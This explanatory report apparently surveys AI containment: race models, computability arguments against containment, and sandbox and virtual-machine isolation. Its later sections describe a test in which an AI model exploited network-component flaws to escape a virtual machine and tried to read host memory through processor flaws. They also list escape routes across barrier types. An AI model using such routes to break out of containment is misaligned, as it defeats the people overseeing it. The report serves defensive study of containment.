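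Turchin himself notes that Yudkowsky objected to multiplying probabilities like this in another context, and suggests that a sufficiently powerful agent would get through every stage. The agent's ability is a shared cause of failure, so an agent that can defeat one barrier is more likely than average to defeat the next.

Repeated attempts aren't independent either. A software flaw usually remains until somebody fixes it, so an agent that has learned to exploit it can do so again and again. The calculation is therefore a poor way to predict when a real container will fail. It is more useful for deciding where to focus effort, and it suggests that developers should look for what their barriers have in common before adding another.

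### The charge of false comfort

An imperfect container might do harm by making people feel safe. Turchin compares it to a bicycle helmet, which he says leads riders to go faster and have worse accidents. He gives no source for this, but the worry about AI doesn't depend on whether it's true. A laboratory with an elaborate container might run an experiment it would otherwise have considered too dangerous. If the container makes each experiment ten times safer and the laboratory runs 20 times as many, the total risk doubles.

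One reply from proponents is that containment gives researchers time to work on alignment and defenders time to fix flaws before a more capable model arrives. This helps only if they use the time well.

Supporters of containment also say that it limits damage even when it doesn't prevent misbehaviour. Anthropic, for instance, aims to cap the damage its products can do. An agent working on a disposable copy of some files can't destroy the originals. The argument is strong when applied to ordinary agents, because people can estimate in advance what those agents can reach, but weaker for a system that may find ways to extend its reach.

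The third reply is that containment produces evidence. If an agent breaks an inner barrier but not the outer one, researchers learn about a weakness without anyone outside getting hurt. The nuclear and aviation industries became safer in much the same way, by studying many small accidents. Such evidence can also correct false confidence. The Trail of Bits test, for example, gave good reason not to trust an ordinary virtual machine. A long run without an escape is harder to interpret, because the system may simply have had no reason to try.

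Under all three replies, containers will still sometimes fail, so the replies work only if those failures are survivable. None of them gives a reason to think containment would hold a superintelligence. Turchin says his measures could help prevent the creation of one but could not contain it.

The replies also assume that developers will accept the expense and effort for as long as the danger lasts. Turchin thinks building a complete version of his system could occupy hundreds or even thousands of people for years and cost billions of dollars, and a new form of AI might make it obsolete immediately.

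## The case that competition will undo containment

Turchin's system might cost billions, which is harder to justify when rivals spend nothing on containment. A developer that tests its models in a strict container spends money and time that a competitor can put into an earlier release. Its agents may also be less useful because they have access to less. People who hold the third view of containment accept that good barriers might work, at least for a while. But they expect customers, investors and governments to reward developers that do without them, so that careful developers either loosen their limits or fall behind.

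### Suleyman's containment problem

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, made this worry widely known with *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar. In an extract published as *From the Page* (2025), he defines containment as the ability to control, limit and, if necessary, shut down technologies, whether they are in development or in use.

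In *Containment for AI*, Suleyman (2024) asks whether societies can control a whole technology, including who gets to build it. This is much broader than limiting what one AI system can reach. He writes that he doesn't mean "putting AI into a sealed box", although he thinks rogue AI malware would need one. The two meanings of containment are connected, because a developer's sandbox restricts only that developer's systems and does nothing about a similar system that somebody else runs without one.

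Suleyman's case that containment is unlikely starts from history. He thinks every foundational technology becomes cheaper and easier to use, and then spreads. Europe had one printing press in the 1440s and around 1,000 of them 50 years later. Carl Benz had sold 69 cars eight years after inventing the first practical automobile, but a little over a century later the world had more than two billion internal combustion engines. According to a review from Air University, a US Air Force institution, Suleyman counts 24 earlier general-purpose technologies that spread around the globe. The reviewer thinks Suleyman overstates the threat from the next one.

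These examples show that useful inventions spread, but they are weaker evidence that limits on them fail. Cars are everywhere, and countries still require brakes and driving licences. Someone could accept Suleyman's whole account of how AI spreads and still expect most agents to run in sandboxes. His argument therefore depends on AI being harder to limit than cars. Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), in a review also titled *The Coming Wave*, list the four features he relies on: AI has uses almost everywhere, improves very quickly, lets small groups have outsized effects, and increasingly acts on its own. The outsized effects matter most here, because a few people running uncontained systems could do great harm even if everyone else was careful.

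Suleyman also doubts that any one company can change the outcome by holding back. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, the host pointed out that Suleyman wanted to slow AI down while his company at the time, Inflection AI, was building one of the world's largest supercomputers. Suleyman replied that "overwhelming incentives", including rivalry between countries, drove the creation of AI models, and that they would be just as likely to appear if he stayed out. That may be true of one company, but if every company reasons this way, together they create the pressure that each treats as unavoidable. Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, calls this a "collective action problem", in which less safe systems might develop faster and operate more freely.

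Restraint can also fail without pressure from competitors. In the same interview, Suleyman described spending two years setting up an outside ethics board for Google. The board had nine members and no legal power to block a technology, and it fell apart within a week of its announcement because of a dispute over one appointment. Google's parent company then lost interest in a plan to turn DeepMind into a separate company with a legal duty to consider everyone its decisions affected.

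In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, Suleyman writes that containment "is not, on the face of it, possible", but that it must be. He considers it necessary because the alternatives are so bad. In *The Coming Wave*, a summary of their book, Bhaskar and Suleyman describe these alternatives as an eventual catastrophe from runaway development or a surveillance state that eliminates both the risk and people's freedoms. They propose ten layers of containment as a path between the two. The innermost layer is technical safety, followed by audits and the use of industry choke points to buy time. Further out are changes to corporate incentives, then licensing and international treaties.

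Mitcham and Fuchs, in *AI's Wave*, find the arguments in Suleyman's book against the possibility of containment compelling and many of its proposals naive. Suleyman wants an "Apollo program" for AI safety, for example, but they think international AI safety is a much messier problem than putting a man on the moon. They also doubt that any nation or international body could detect and stop dangerous development everywhere, even if containment is necessary.

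### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned a similar worry into a small mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each decides how much speed to sacrifice for safety. The model has five quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's ability to build the AI. Each team gets a random value between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
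- *µ* is the highest possible ability. A high µ means that ability matters a lot compared with cutting corners.
- *s* is a team's safety level, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Containment would count towards it, along with every other precaution.
- *e* is the enmity between teams, from 0 to 1.

The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward rivals. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

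Consider two teams with *e* = 1 and µ = 1, neither of which knows anybody's ability, including its own. If both start with a safety level of 0.9, each wins half the time. A team that cuts its level by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about 0.01. Winning rather than losing is worth 0.9 to it, so the cut gains it about 0.009. The cut also makes a disaster more likely in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway, which costs it 0.005. The cut therefore pays, and the other team has the same reason to make it. They keep cutting until the gain and the cost are equal. This is a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its own choice alone:

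*s* = µ / (*en*) = 1 / (1 × 2) = 0.5

The chance of disaster has risen from 10% to 50%, yet each team still wins only half the time. Each team's expected payoff has fallen from 0.45 to 0.25. Both would be better off if they returned to 0.9, but a team that returned alone would win only 18% of the time.

Suppose the teams' abilities are 0.8 and 0.5. If each team knows only its own ability, it sets its safety level at *c* / (*en* − *e* + 1), which is 0.4 for the stronger team and 0.25 for the weaker. The stronger team wins, with a 60% chance of disaster. If both abilities are public, the weaker team could abandon all precautions and score 0.5, so the stronger team has to cut its safety level to 0.3 to match that score, which raises the chance of disaster to 70%. When abilities are public, the winner's safety level equals its lead in ability divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a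 close race is especially dangerous.

The paper's formulas also give the chance of disaster averaged over all possible abilities. With µ = 1, it is:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Only its own ability | 67% | 56% | 83% |
| Everybody's ability | 67% | 42% | 83% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk in this model, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. Adding teams usually raises the risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. In the 2013 model, adding teams lowers the risk only when teams know just their own abilities and ability matters a great deal. Only weak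 teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

Surprisingly, the teams are safest when no team knows anything about any team's ability, including its own. Once teams know their own ability, learning their rivals' abilities can raise or lower the risk, depending on how hostile the teams are to each other and how much ability matters.

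The percentages depend heavily on µ, which nobody has measured for real AI development, so they shouldn't be read as forecasts. Doubling µ to 2 lowers the three risks for two bitter rivals to 0%, 33% and 42%. For containment, the key question is how much speed a developer actually gains by removing a barrier.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, each unit of safety reduces speed by the same amount, but real barriers vary in how much they slow developers. Running a coding agent in a sandbox slows its maker very little, which may be why the better-documented coding tools come with one. An air gap around a large training project would be far more burdensome. Competition should therefore threaten the most burdensome barriers first, including those people would want for the most dangerous systems.

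Some customers will also pay for barriers. A bank may prefer an agent that cannot send the bank's files to strangers, so containing the agent could help its developer win business. This gives developers a reason to protect their customers, but a much weaker reason to contain models during training, because customers don't see this containment and mostly wouldn't benefit from it directly.

The model also assumes that a disaster harms every team equally, so a winner that causes one ends up with 0, like the teams it beat. In reality, the winner might face lawsuits and lose its customers while its rivals carried on. If causing a disaster leaves the winner with −0.5 instead of 0, the two teams that don't know anyone's ability, including their own, choose a safety level of 0.83 instead of 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 17%. But a penalty deters a developer only if it expects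 the penalty to be enforced. After a very large disaster, the company might be bankrupt, or there might be no functioning court.

A law that set a minimum safety level would help, because no team would fall behind the others by obeying a rule that bound them all. The law would do little about rivals it didn't cover.

*To regulate or not* (2019) describes a longer race in which developers make choices over many rounds. Unsafe developers move faster and save the cost of precautions, but they bear the risk themselves. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a similar game. They paired participants and analysed 338 people's choices. In each round, a player could develop safely and move one step, or develop unsafely, move one and a half steps and earn more. The more often players chose the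 unsafe option, the greater their own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending with each further round.

Players often chose the unsafe option even when the maximum risk was 90%. The researchers had expected people to play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. In an unplanned analysis, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so.

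Falling behind also seemed to encourage risk-taking, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models, so the paper's title is stronger than its evidence. The experiment still suggests that personal risk may not be enough to stop people from racing, although its players had no boards, regulators or customers to answer to.

### Whether rivals have to race

Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose its safety level only once, whereas real developers can watch and respond to one another for years. After Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development in September 2026, Fudenberg and Koh asked when profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention (*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026). In their model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading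 firm's AI gets ahead of the safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits permanently.

If that risk is low compared with the profits from going faster, the firms race. If it is high, only restraint is stable, and a firm that gets too far ahead pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels, racing and restraint are both stable, so two firms could be stuck in a race even though they would keep to a slower pace once they had established it.

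Suppose, for instance, that both firms' profits would grow by 4% a year if they raced and by 2% if they kept pace with safety research. They would be better off keeping pace if racing carried a constant disaster risk of at least 2% a year. At 1% a year they would do better by racing, although that risk adds up to a 39% chance of disaster over 50 years. The firms in this model care only about their own lost profits, so they could accept a risk that is far too high for everyone else.

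Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. The 2013 model found ignorance safest because its teams choose only once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, teams choose repeatedly, so seeing a rival's progress also lets them slow down on the condition that the rival does too. The repeated game is closer to how AI companies operate, which makes the 2013 model's case for secrecy much less convincing.

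Some critics deny that racing is in anyone's interest. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the usual argument for racing, which treats it as a prisoner's dilemma where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The paper argues that racing increases several risks, that people may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. Khooshabeh and Underwood similarly argue that states compete by choice and could cooperate if they gave up some of their power.

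Governments may still race even when racing is against their interests. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who find it unacceptable to lag behind a rival could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. In the 2013 model, this would correspond to very high enmity. A good argument against racing helps only if officials on both sides believe it and believe that the other side does too.

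### Two precedents from arms control

Countries have sometimes restrained dangerous technologies despite intense rivalry, and nuclear weapons are the usual example. Nobody has used one in war since 1945, and arsenals are well below their 1980s peak. Suleyman calls this "a very partial and uneasy exception" to the rule that technologies spread, because thousands of warheads remain deployed and there have been many accidents and close calls. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a briefing paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty helped stigmatize nuclear weapons and suggests that similar moral pressure could discourage dangerous AI development.

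Like nuclear technology, AI has both peaceful and violent uses, and great powers compete over it. But governments build nuclear weapons, while companies build most AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reports that firms built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments built two. A bomb also needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make. The rough equivalent for AI is the large number of advanced chips needed to train a leading model, but after training, anyone who gets hold of the model can copy it. The nuclear precedent therefore gives some hope of restricting a few enormous training projects, but it is much less relevant to the millions of people who use agents at work.

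The Biological Weapons Convention is a less encouraging precedent. It forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but the Soviet Union violated it on a large scale. Even so, *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology*, an article in the journal *Orbis*, argues that the treaties against biological and chemical weapons have probably greatly reduced those weapons' impact on world affairs. When the article was written, Syria was the only state that had recently claimed to have biological weapons, and scientists could not admit to working on them.

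Violations of AI containment, like violations of a ban on biological weapons, would be easier to hide than nuclear ones. A weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine laboratory, and nobody can tell from outside a data centre what limits apply to the models inside. The temptation to cheat is probably greater with AI, because a developer that quietly drops a restriction may have a better product to sell, while the Soviet biological weapons programme had no market for its work. An agreement to contain AI could survive some cheating if the cheaters gained only a modest lead, but it would be much less useful if a single uncontained system could do irreversible harm.

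## Whether computability theory rules containment out

If containment were mathematically impossible, neither treaties nor better sandboxes would help much. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue that total containment is impossible in principle. They rely on computability theory, the study of which problems a computer could solve with unlimited time and memory. The Max Planck Society went further in its press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, calling control of such an AI "fundamentally impossible". The proof holds under its own definitions, but it establishes a much narrower result than either title suggests.

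### The halting problem

Some computer programs finish, or "halt", and others run forever. A program that counts down from ten and stops at zero will halt. A program that starts at one and keeps adding one until it reaches zero will never halt.

Other programs are much harder to judge. A student could take a few minutes to write one that goes through the even numbers from four upwards and stops if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. But this program halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and mathematicians were unable to settle that question for centuries. Running the program doesn't help much, because if it is still going after a year, it might stop the next day.

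The halting problem is to find one procedure that can determine, in finite time, whether any given program will halt on any given input. In the 1930s, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no such procedure exists. Computer scientists call problems like this undecidable.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose a perfect halting tester existed. A programmer could then write a program that runs the tester on its own code and does the opposite of what the tester predicts. The program would loop forever if the tester predicted that it would halt, and halt if the tester predicted that it would run forever. The tester is wrong either way, so a perfect one can't exist.

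Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply the same trick to AI in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They imagine a model that contains a copy of the program meant to verify its safety. The model runs the verifier on itself and gives a bad output if the verifier approves it.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues divide containment into two tasks. One procedure predicts whether a program will harm humans, and another lets the program run if and only if the prediction is that it won't. They show that the predictor cannot exist:

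1. Suppose a procedure called Harm could always tell whether any program, given any input, would harm humans.
2. Take any program and any input. Build a second program that runs the first one in isolation and then does something harmful if the first one finishes.
3. The first program can't hurt anyone while it runs in isolation. The combined program therefore does harm only if the first program halts.
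4. Run Harm on the combined program. If the answer is "harmful", the first program halts. If the answer is "harmless", it runs forever.
5. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So Harm cannot exist.

For example, the first program could be the one that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, and the harmful act could be deleting a hospital's records. To judge the combined program correctly, Harm would have to settle the conjecture.

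The argument so far is about all possible programs, and a superintelligence would be only one of them. To apply the argument to a single program, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program a computer can run and could take at least one harmful action. Predicting its behaviour in every situation would then include predicting the behaviour of every program it might run.

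This argument depends very little on intelligence. Apart from its limited memory, an old home computer can also run any program, so the theorem would apply to it as soon as somebody connected it to something dangerous. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without proof that the programs are safe. Nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't eventually lead to a nuclear war, but people use their phones anyway. They write that computability theory cannot determine whether a superintelligence could be safe in this practical sense.

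### Rice's theorem

The harm result is an instance of a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice's theorem applies to properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has the property. For example, no procedure can always tell whether a program will ever print the word "attack".

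The theorem doesn't cover properties of how a program is built. One example, from Brown University course slides, is having exactly three internal states, which anyone can check by counting. Alfonseca and colleagues omit this exception when they state the theorem, and *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) argues that the omission matters for containment.

Fox uses Lampson's idea of confinement, under which a program must not leak secrets while it runs. If two programs always give the same answers, but one briefly writes a password into memory that an observer can read before erasing it, only that one leaks. Confinement in this sense depends on how a program runs, not just on what it computes, so Rice's theorem can't show that it is undecidable. Fox accepts that Alfonseca and colleagues would be right if containment meant only never giving a harmful output.

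This doesn't make confinement any easier to check. Fox still suspects that the problem is undecidable, partly because of Yudkowsky's role-playing trials. But those trials are evidence that people can be persuaded, which has no bearing on whether a mathematical problem has a general solution.

### Rejecting whatever nobody can prove safe

Within weeks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The centre accepts that no procedure can judge every program, but points out that developers only need to judge the particular programs they want to run. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Even Yampolskiy grants that Alfonseca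 and colleagues prove their result only for arbitrary programs.

A developer could therefore use a cautious test, which approves a program only if it can prove the program safe and rejects everything else. Programmers rely on tests like this every day. A type checker examines a program before it runs and looks for operations that make no sense, such as dividing a number by a word. According to the University of Washington's *CSE341, Fall 2011, Lecture 18 Summary* (2011), no checker can do all of the following for almost any property worth checking:

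- always finish;
- reject every program that could do the forbidden thing;
- accept every program that couldn't.

Designers of modern languages usually give up the last of these, so their type checkers reject some harmless programs. Suppose a program contains the instruction "if 1 equals 2, divide 3 by 'hello'; otherwise, print 42". The program will never attempt the division, but a typical type checker rejects it because the checker doesn't work out which branch will run.

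Rejecting a safe program often does little harm, since the programmer can usually rewrite it in a form that passes. But a cautious test can also be useless. University of Washington notes on type systems describe one that treats every operation as an error, so it never approves an unsafe program but allows only an empty one. A cautious test's value therefore depends on how many useful programs pass it, and computability theory doesn't determine that number.

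The cautious test can avoid approving any harmful machine by making only one kind of error, rejecting harmless ones. Those rejections waste money and make the system less useful, but they don't make it less safe. Alfonseca and colleagues are right that, at best, a general test will leave people with an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in judging whether a machine is harmful, but all of those errors can be needless rejections. The cautious test would not count as containment under the definition in their proof, which requires the developer to let every harmless program run.

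Alfonseca and colleagues answer the point about particular programs by arguing that even a single known program is impossible to predict in general if it will run any other program it is given. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and that even a very capable AI wouldn't need to, because the problems people want solved aren't arbitrary. This is reasonable in principle, but a coding agent's job is to write and run new programs. Its developer would have to put each of those programs through the cautious test too, or run them where they can do no damage.

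### Isolation doesn't require prediction

The theorem is about prediction, while most containment measures take away a system's means of doing harm. These measures can work without prediction, just as a prison can hold someone without anybody knowing what the prisoner would do if released. For example, an agent with no network connection can't send data over a network, whatever its program computes.

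The proof depends on isolation. In its third step, an arbitrary program runs without hurting anyone because it has no effect on the outside world. The combined program can cause harm only because it includes a harmful action. If the developer removes that action, it is easy to tell whether the program will harm anyone, even if nobody can tell whether it will halt. The Max Planck Society's press release describes walling an AI off from the internet and all other devices as a separate option, and the drawback it gives is that the AI would be less useful, not that isolation is impossible.

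Developers can also check actions one at a time. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, a 2006 paper on enforcing security rules on untrusted programs, compares analysing a program before it runs, monitoring it while it runs, and rewriting it so that it obeys the rules. A monitor only has to recognise a forbidden action and stop the program before the action takes effect, so it doesn't have to predict everything the program will do. A network filter works this way when it blocks a connection to an address that isn't on the allowlist.

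This works well for actions that people can recognise as forbidden, but much less well for actions whose harm depends on what happens next. A filter can block an email to an unapproved address, but it may be unable to detect that an email to an approved address will persuade the reader to do something disastrous. The mathematics also assumes perfect isolation, whereas a real computer may have covert channels that its builders never noticed.

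### Finite memory barely helps

The halting problem is undecidable for an ideal computer with unlimited memory, but real computers have finite memory. A computer with *M* bits of memory can be in at most 2^*M* states. If it runs without outside input for more steps than that, it must have returned to an earlier state, so it will repeat the same steps forever. In principle, a tester could wait that long and always find out whether the program halts.

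In practice, the wait would be far too long. Melo and colleagues suggest about 2^80 as a manageable number of states, which is how many a computer has with 80 bits of memory, enough for ten characters of plain text. One megabit, or 125 kilobytes, allows 2^1,000,000 states, a number with 301,030 digits. Melo and colleagues add that checking one computer would take a much bigger computer, which would in turn need an even bigger one to check it.

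A time limit is more useful. If a program may run for only a million steps, a tester can run it in isolation for that long and see whether it finishes. The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues does not apply to such programs, at least if the tester has more time than they do. But for an AI that acts in the world, the tester would also need to simulate how people and other machines respond, and limiting the AI's running time does not make this feasible.

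It can be hard to prove whether even a very small program will ever stop. In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues wrote that about 40 machines with just five internal states probably ran forever, but that nobody had proved it. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024. Existing methods will always fail on some larger machines, but the general problem being undecidable doesn't mean that any particular machine is beyond analysis.

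### Why neural networks are hard to test cautiously

A single pass through a neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI models, always finishes because it takes a fixed number of simple operations, such as addition and multiplication. Halting is therefore not the main difficulty. Melo and colleagues point out that one could, in theory, check the network's safety by trying every possible input. In practice, there are too many inputs to try. A model that reads 1,000 word fragments, each from a vocabulary of 100,000, has 10^5,000 possible inputs, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

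A cautious test would have to prove something about all those inputs without trying them one by one. Type checkers can do this because people design programming languages so that each instruction has a known effect. A large network consists of billions of numbers produced by training, most of which have no known meaning on their own. Researchers can prove limited facts about some networks, such as that an output will always lie between zero and one. They don't know how to prove that a large language model will never help someone cause harm, so a strict test for this would reject every such model, including any that were safe.

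The forbidden behaviour is also hard to define. According to the University of Washington's lecture summary, no type system can guarantee that a program is correct without a full specification of what it should do. A checker can't detect that the programmer wrote a plus sign but meant a minus. Nobody has specified "harms humans" precisely enough for a proof, and the same paragraph about a disease might help a doctor or a poisoner.

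Melo and colleagues propose checking each output instead of the whole network. A second program, which they call a judge, examines the output and replaces it with a harmless default if it classifies the output as harmful. As long as the judge always finishes and is always right, nothing harmful gets through. They accept that defining the judge is the hard part. If the output is itself a program, the halting problem applies again, and the judge will have to reject some harmless code.

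Agents weaken the guarantee further. An agent runs its model repeatedly, so the process may never end even though each pass does. A judge that approves each output separately may also miss harm that builds up over many steps. Melo and colleagues propose building agents from parts already proved safe and making them always stop after a limited number of steps. The 2025 journal version has a bolder title, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, but stopping only makes safety possible to check in principle, and an agent can do a great deal of damage before it stops.

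### What the proof supports

The theorem means that no company or regulator will ever have a scanner that always reaches a correct verdict on any AI system, so it is a good reason to reject plans that rely on one, and any claim to sell one is false. The theorem also supports building systems from the start so that people can prove things about them, which Melo and colleagues and CSER both recommend.

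Computability theory gives much less support to the claim that a particular AI will escape from a particular container. Still, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, use the halting problem to argue that perfect alignment and full control of agents are unattainable. They suggest letting agents with different goals keep one another in check. But a group of interacting programs is equivalent to one larger program, so predicting whether the group will stay safe is also undecidable in general. If undecidability ruled out containment, it would also rule out their proposal.

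A cautious proof may be more useful for the container than for the AI inside. People write isolation software by hand, it can be far smaller than a modern model, and "this program cannot write to that memory" is much easier to define than "this program will not harm humans". Engineers have already verified a few small operating-system kernels this way. A developer with such a proof would not need to know whether the model will try to escape or what it will compute next, as long as the hardware behaves as the proof assumes and nobody gives the model another way out.

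## Whether isolation software can hold against a capable attacker

Almost nobody runs AI agents behind isolation software that comes with a mathematical proof. The usual sandbox or virtual machine is ordinary software, which people can judge only by its design, its past flaws and how it holds up under attack. Researchers keep finding serious flaws in isolation software, but attackers seem to have broken out of the best-maintained systems very rarely.

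### Attack surface

A program's attack surface is all the places where an attacker can give it input. For a virtual machine, this includes all the software outside the machine that responds to what the contained program does. Suppose an agent draws a picture on its virtual screen. Software on the real computer receives the picture, works out its size and stores it in memory. If that software doesn't check that the picture fits in the memory set aside for it, the agent might overwrite the memory next to it.

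Each added feature brings more code of this kind. Trail of Bits points out that a virtual machine has to share something to be useful, because its owner wants to see the agent's screen, move files in and out, and usually allow some network access. In the firm's August 2026 test, the model could use flaws in a component the researcher had never heard of, which connected his virtual machine to the network. The model also found a flaw in the display software but couldn't exploit it because the machine was running without a display.

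A feature can be dangerous even if nobody uses it. In 2015, a researcher disclosed a flaw in the virtual floppy disk drive of QEMU, a widely used program for running virtual machines. The flaw dated from 2004 and could let a program escape its virtual machine. Hardly anybody needed floppy disks by 2015, but many virtual machines still included the drive.

A small attack surface also gives defenders a realistic chance of finding every flaw. Suppose they have a 90% chance of finding and fixing each flaw in a barrier. If the barrier starts with four flaws, the chance that none remains is 0.9^4, or about 66%. If it starts with 100, the chance is about 0.003%. Even with a 99% chance of fixing each flaw, defenders would have only about a 37% chance of fixing all 100. One remaining flaw isn't always enough for an attacker to escape, because an escape may require several. Still, removing unneeded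 features may help more than searching the remaining code a little harder.

### What each barrier shares with the outside

This report has used "container" for any box that holds an AI system, but software engineers use the word for one kind of sandbox. A software container gives a program its own view of the computer's files and other programs. The program still uses the host computer's kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices.

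| Barrier | What it shares with the outside | What could let an agent out |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on the user's own system | The kernel and many of the user's files and tools | A kernel flaw, or a permitted change that takes effect outside |
| Software container | The kernel | A kernel flaw, or permissions that are too broad |
| Virtual machine | The physical processor and memory, and the software that simulates its devices | A flaw in that software or in the hardware |
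| Separate computer | Networks, storage and management systems | A flaw or password that opens another machine |
| Air-gapped computer | People, removable drives and physical surroundings | Somebody carrying code or data across |

Software containers start quickly and waste little computing power, but one critical kernel flaw can undermine every container on a machine. Alex Zenla, the technology chief of the security firm Edera, makes this point in LinuxInsider's *Edera Is Closing the GPU Security Gap for Autonomous AI*. She adds that if thousands of agents share a kernel, each is another potential attacker against it. Zenla has a commercial interest in this argument because Edera sells stronger isolation, but NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* also recommends using virtual machines to separate the sandbox's kernel from the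 host's. The guidance ranks this below restricting network traffic and blocking changes to files outside the agent's workspace, both of which it lists as mandatory.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a program that takes over that kernel is still inside the virtual machine. To escape, it then has to attack the software that simulates the machine's hardware. Firecracker, which the model in the Trail of Bits test failed to escape, keeps this software small by simulating only a handful of devices. But many AI programs need graphics processors. LinuxInsider describes a common arrangement that, for speed, bypasses the host's operating system and gives a virtual machine direct access to a physical graphics processor. The virtual machine then shares another complicated piece of hardware with the outside.

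Convenience can also lead a developer to choose a barrier that shares more with the user's system. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that programmers customise their laptops heavily and that reproducing that setup in a software container can take a lot of work. Codex therefore runs commands on the user's existing system and restricts them there, which by default leaves most of the user's files readable, perhaps including some that hold passwords. OpenAI also warns that an agent could alter a tool that the user's own software later runs outside the sandbox. This could happen even if the sandbox enforced every rule its designers gave it.

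Putting the agent on a separate computer removes the shared kernel, processor and memory. If that computer is on a network, the agent can still try to break into other machines. An air gap removes the network too. In October 2026, researchers including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio called for organisations to air-gap AI models with strong hacking abilities. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* put the number of signatories at over 200, and dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* (2026) at over 400.

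TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion article by the chief executive of the software company Coder, complains that people call very different things "sandboxed". He recommends a published scale that rates each part of a sandbox from 0 to 4:

- 0: nothing enforces the limit.
- 1: the contained program can ignore the limit.
- 2: software enforces the limit, but an operator could change it.
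- 3: the kernel enforces the limit, and nobody can undo it once it applies.
- 4: whatever needs protecting isn't in the sandbox at all.

The scale captures an important difference between forbidding an agent to read a password and never giving it the password. But it gives a 4 to small virtual machines, which are still software and can have flaws. According to the article, almost all the product scores published so far come from documentation instead of hands-on testing.

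### The record before AI agents

Security researchers have found many flaws that let programs escape from virtual machines, and have demonstrated such escapes at hacking competitions. Criminals and spies also use these flaws. In March 2025, Broadcom fixed three flaws in its VMware products after attackers had begun exploiting them. Together, the flaws could let an attacker who controlled a virtual machine take over the computer it ran on.

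Even error-free isolation software can fail if the hardware beneath it leaks data. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, flaws that affected most modern processors. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions will come next and starts on them early. If it guesses wrong, it discards the results, but the work leaves traces in its cache. The researchers showed that a program could use these traces to work out data it had no permission to read, in some cases from another virtual machine on the same computer. This resembles Lampson's covert channel, except that the program being spied on doesn't have to cooperate.

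The 2018 flaws let an attacker read data but not run commands outside the barrier, though a stolen password might make that possible too. Manufacturers and operating-system developers released protections, but some of these slow computers down, so some people turn them off. The Trail of Bits researcher had turned them off on his test machine. The model detected this and tried to read the host's memory through processor flaws, but the results were too unreliable to use.

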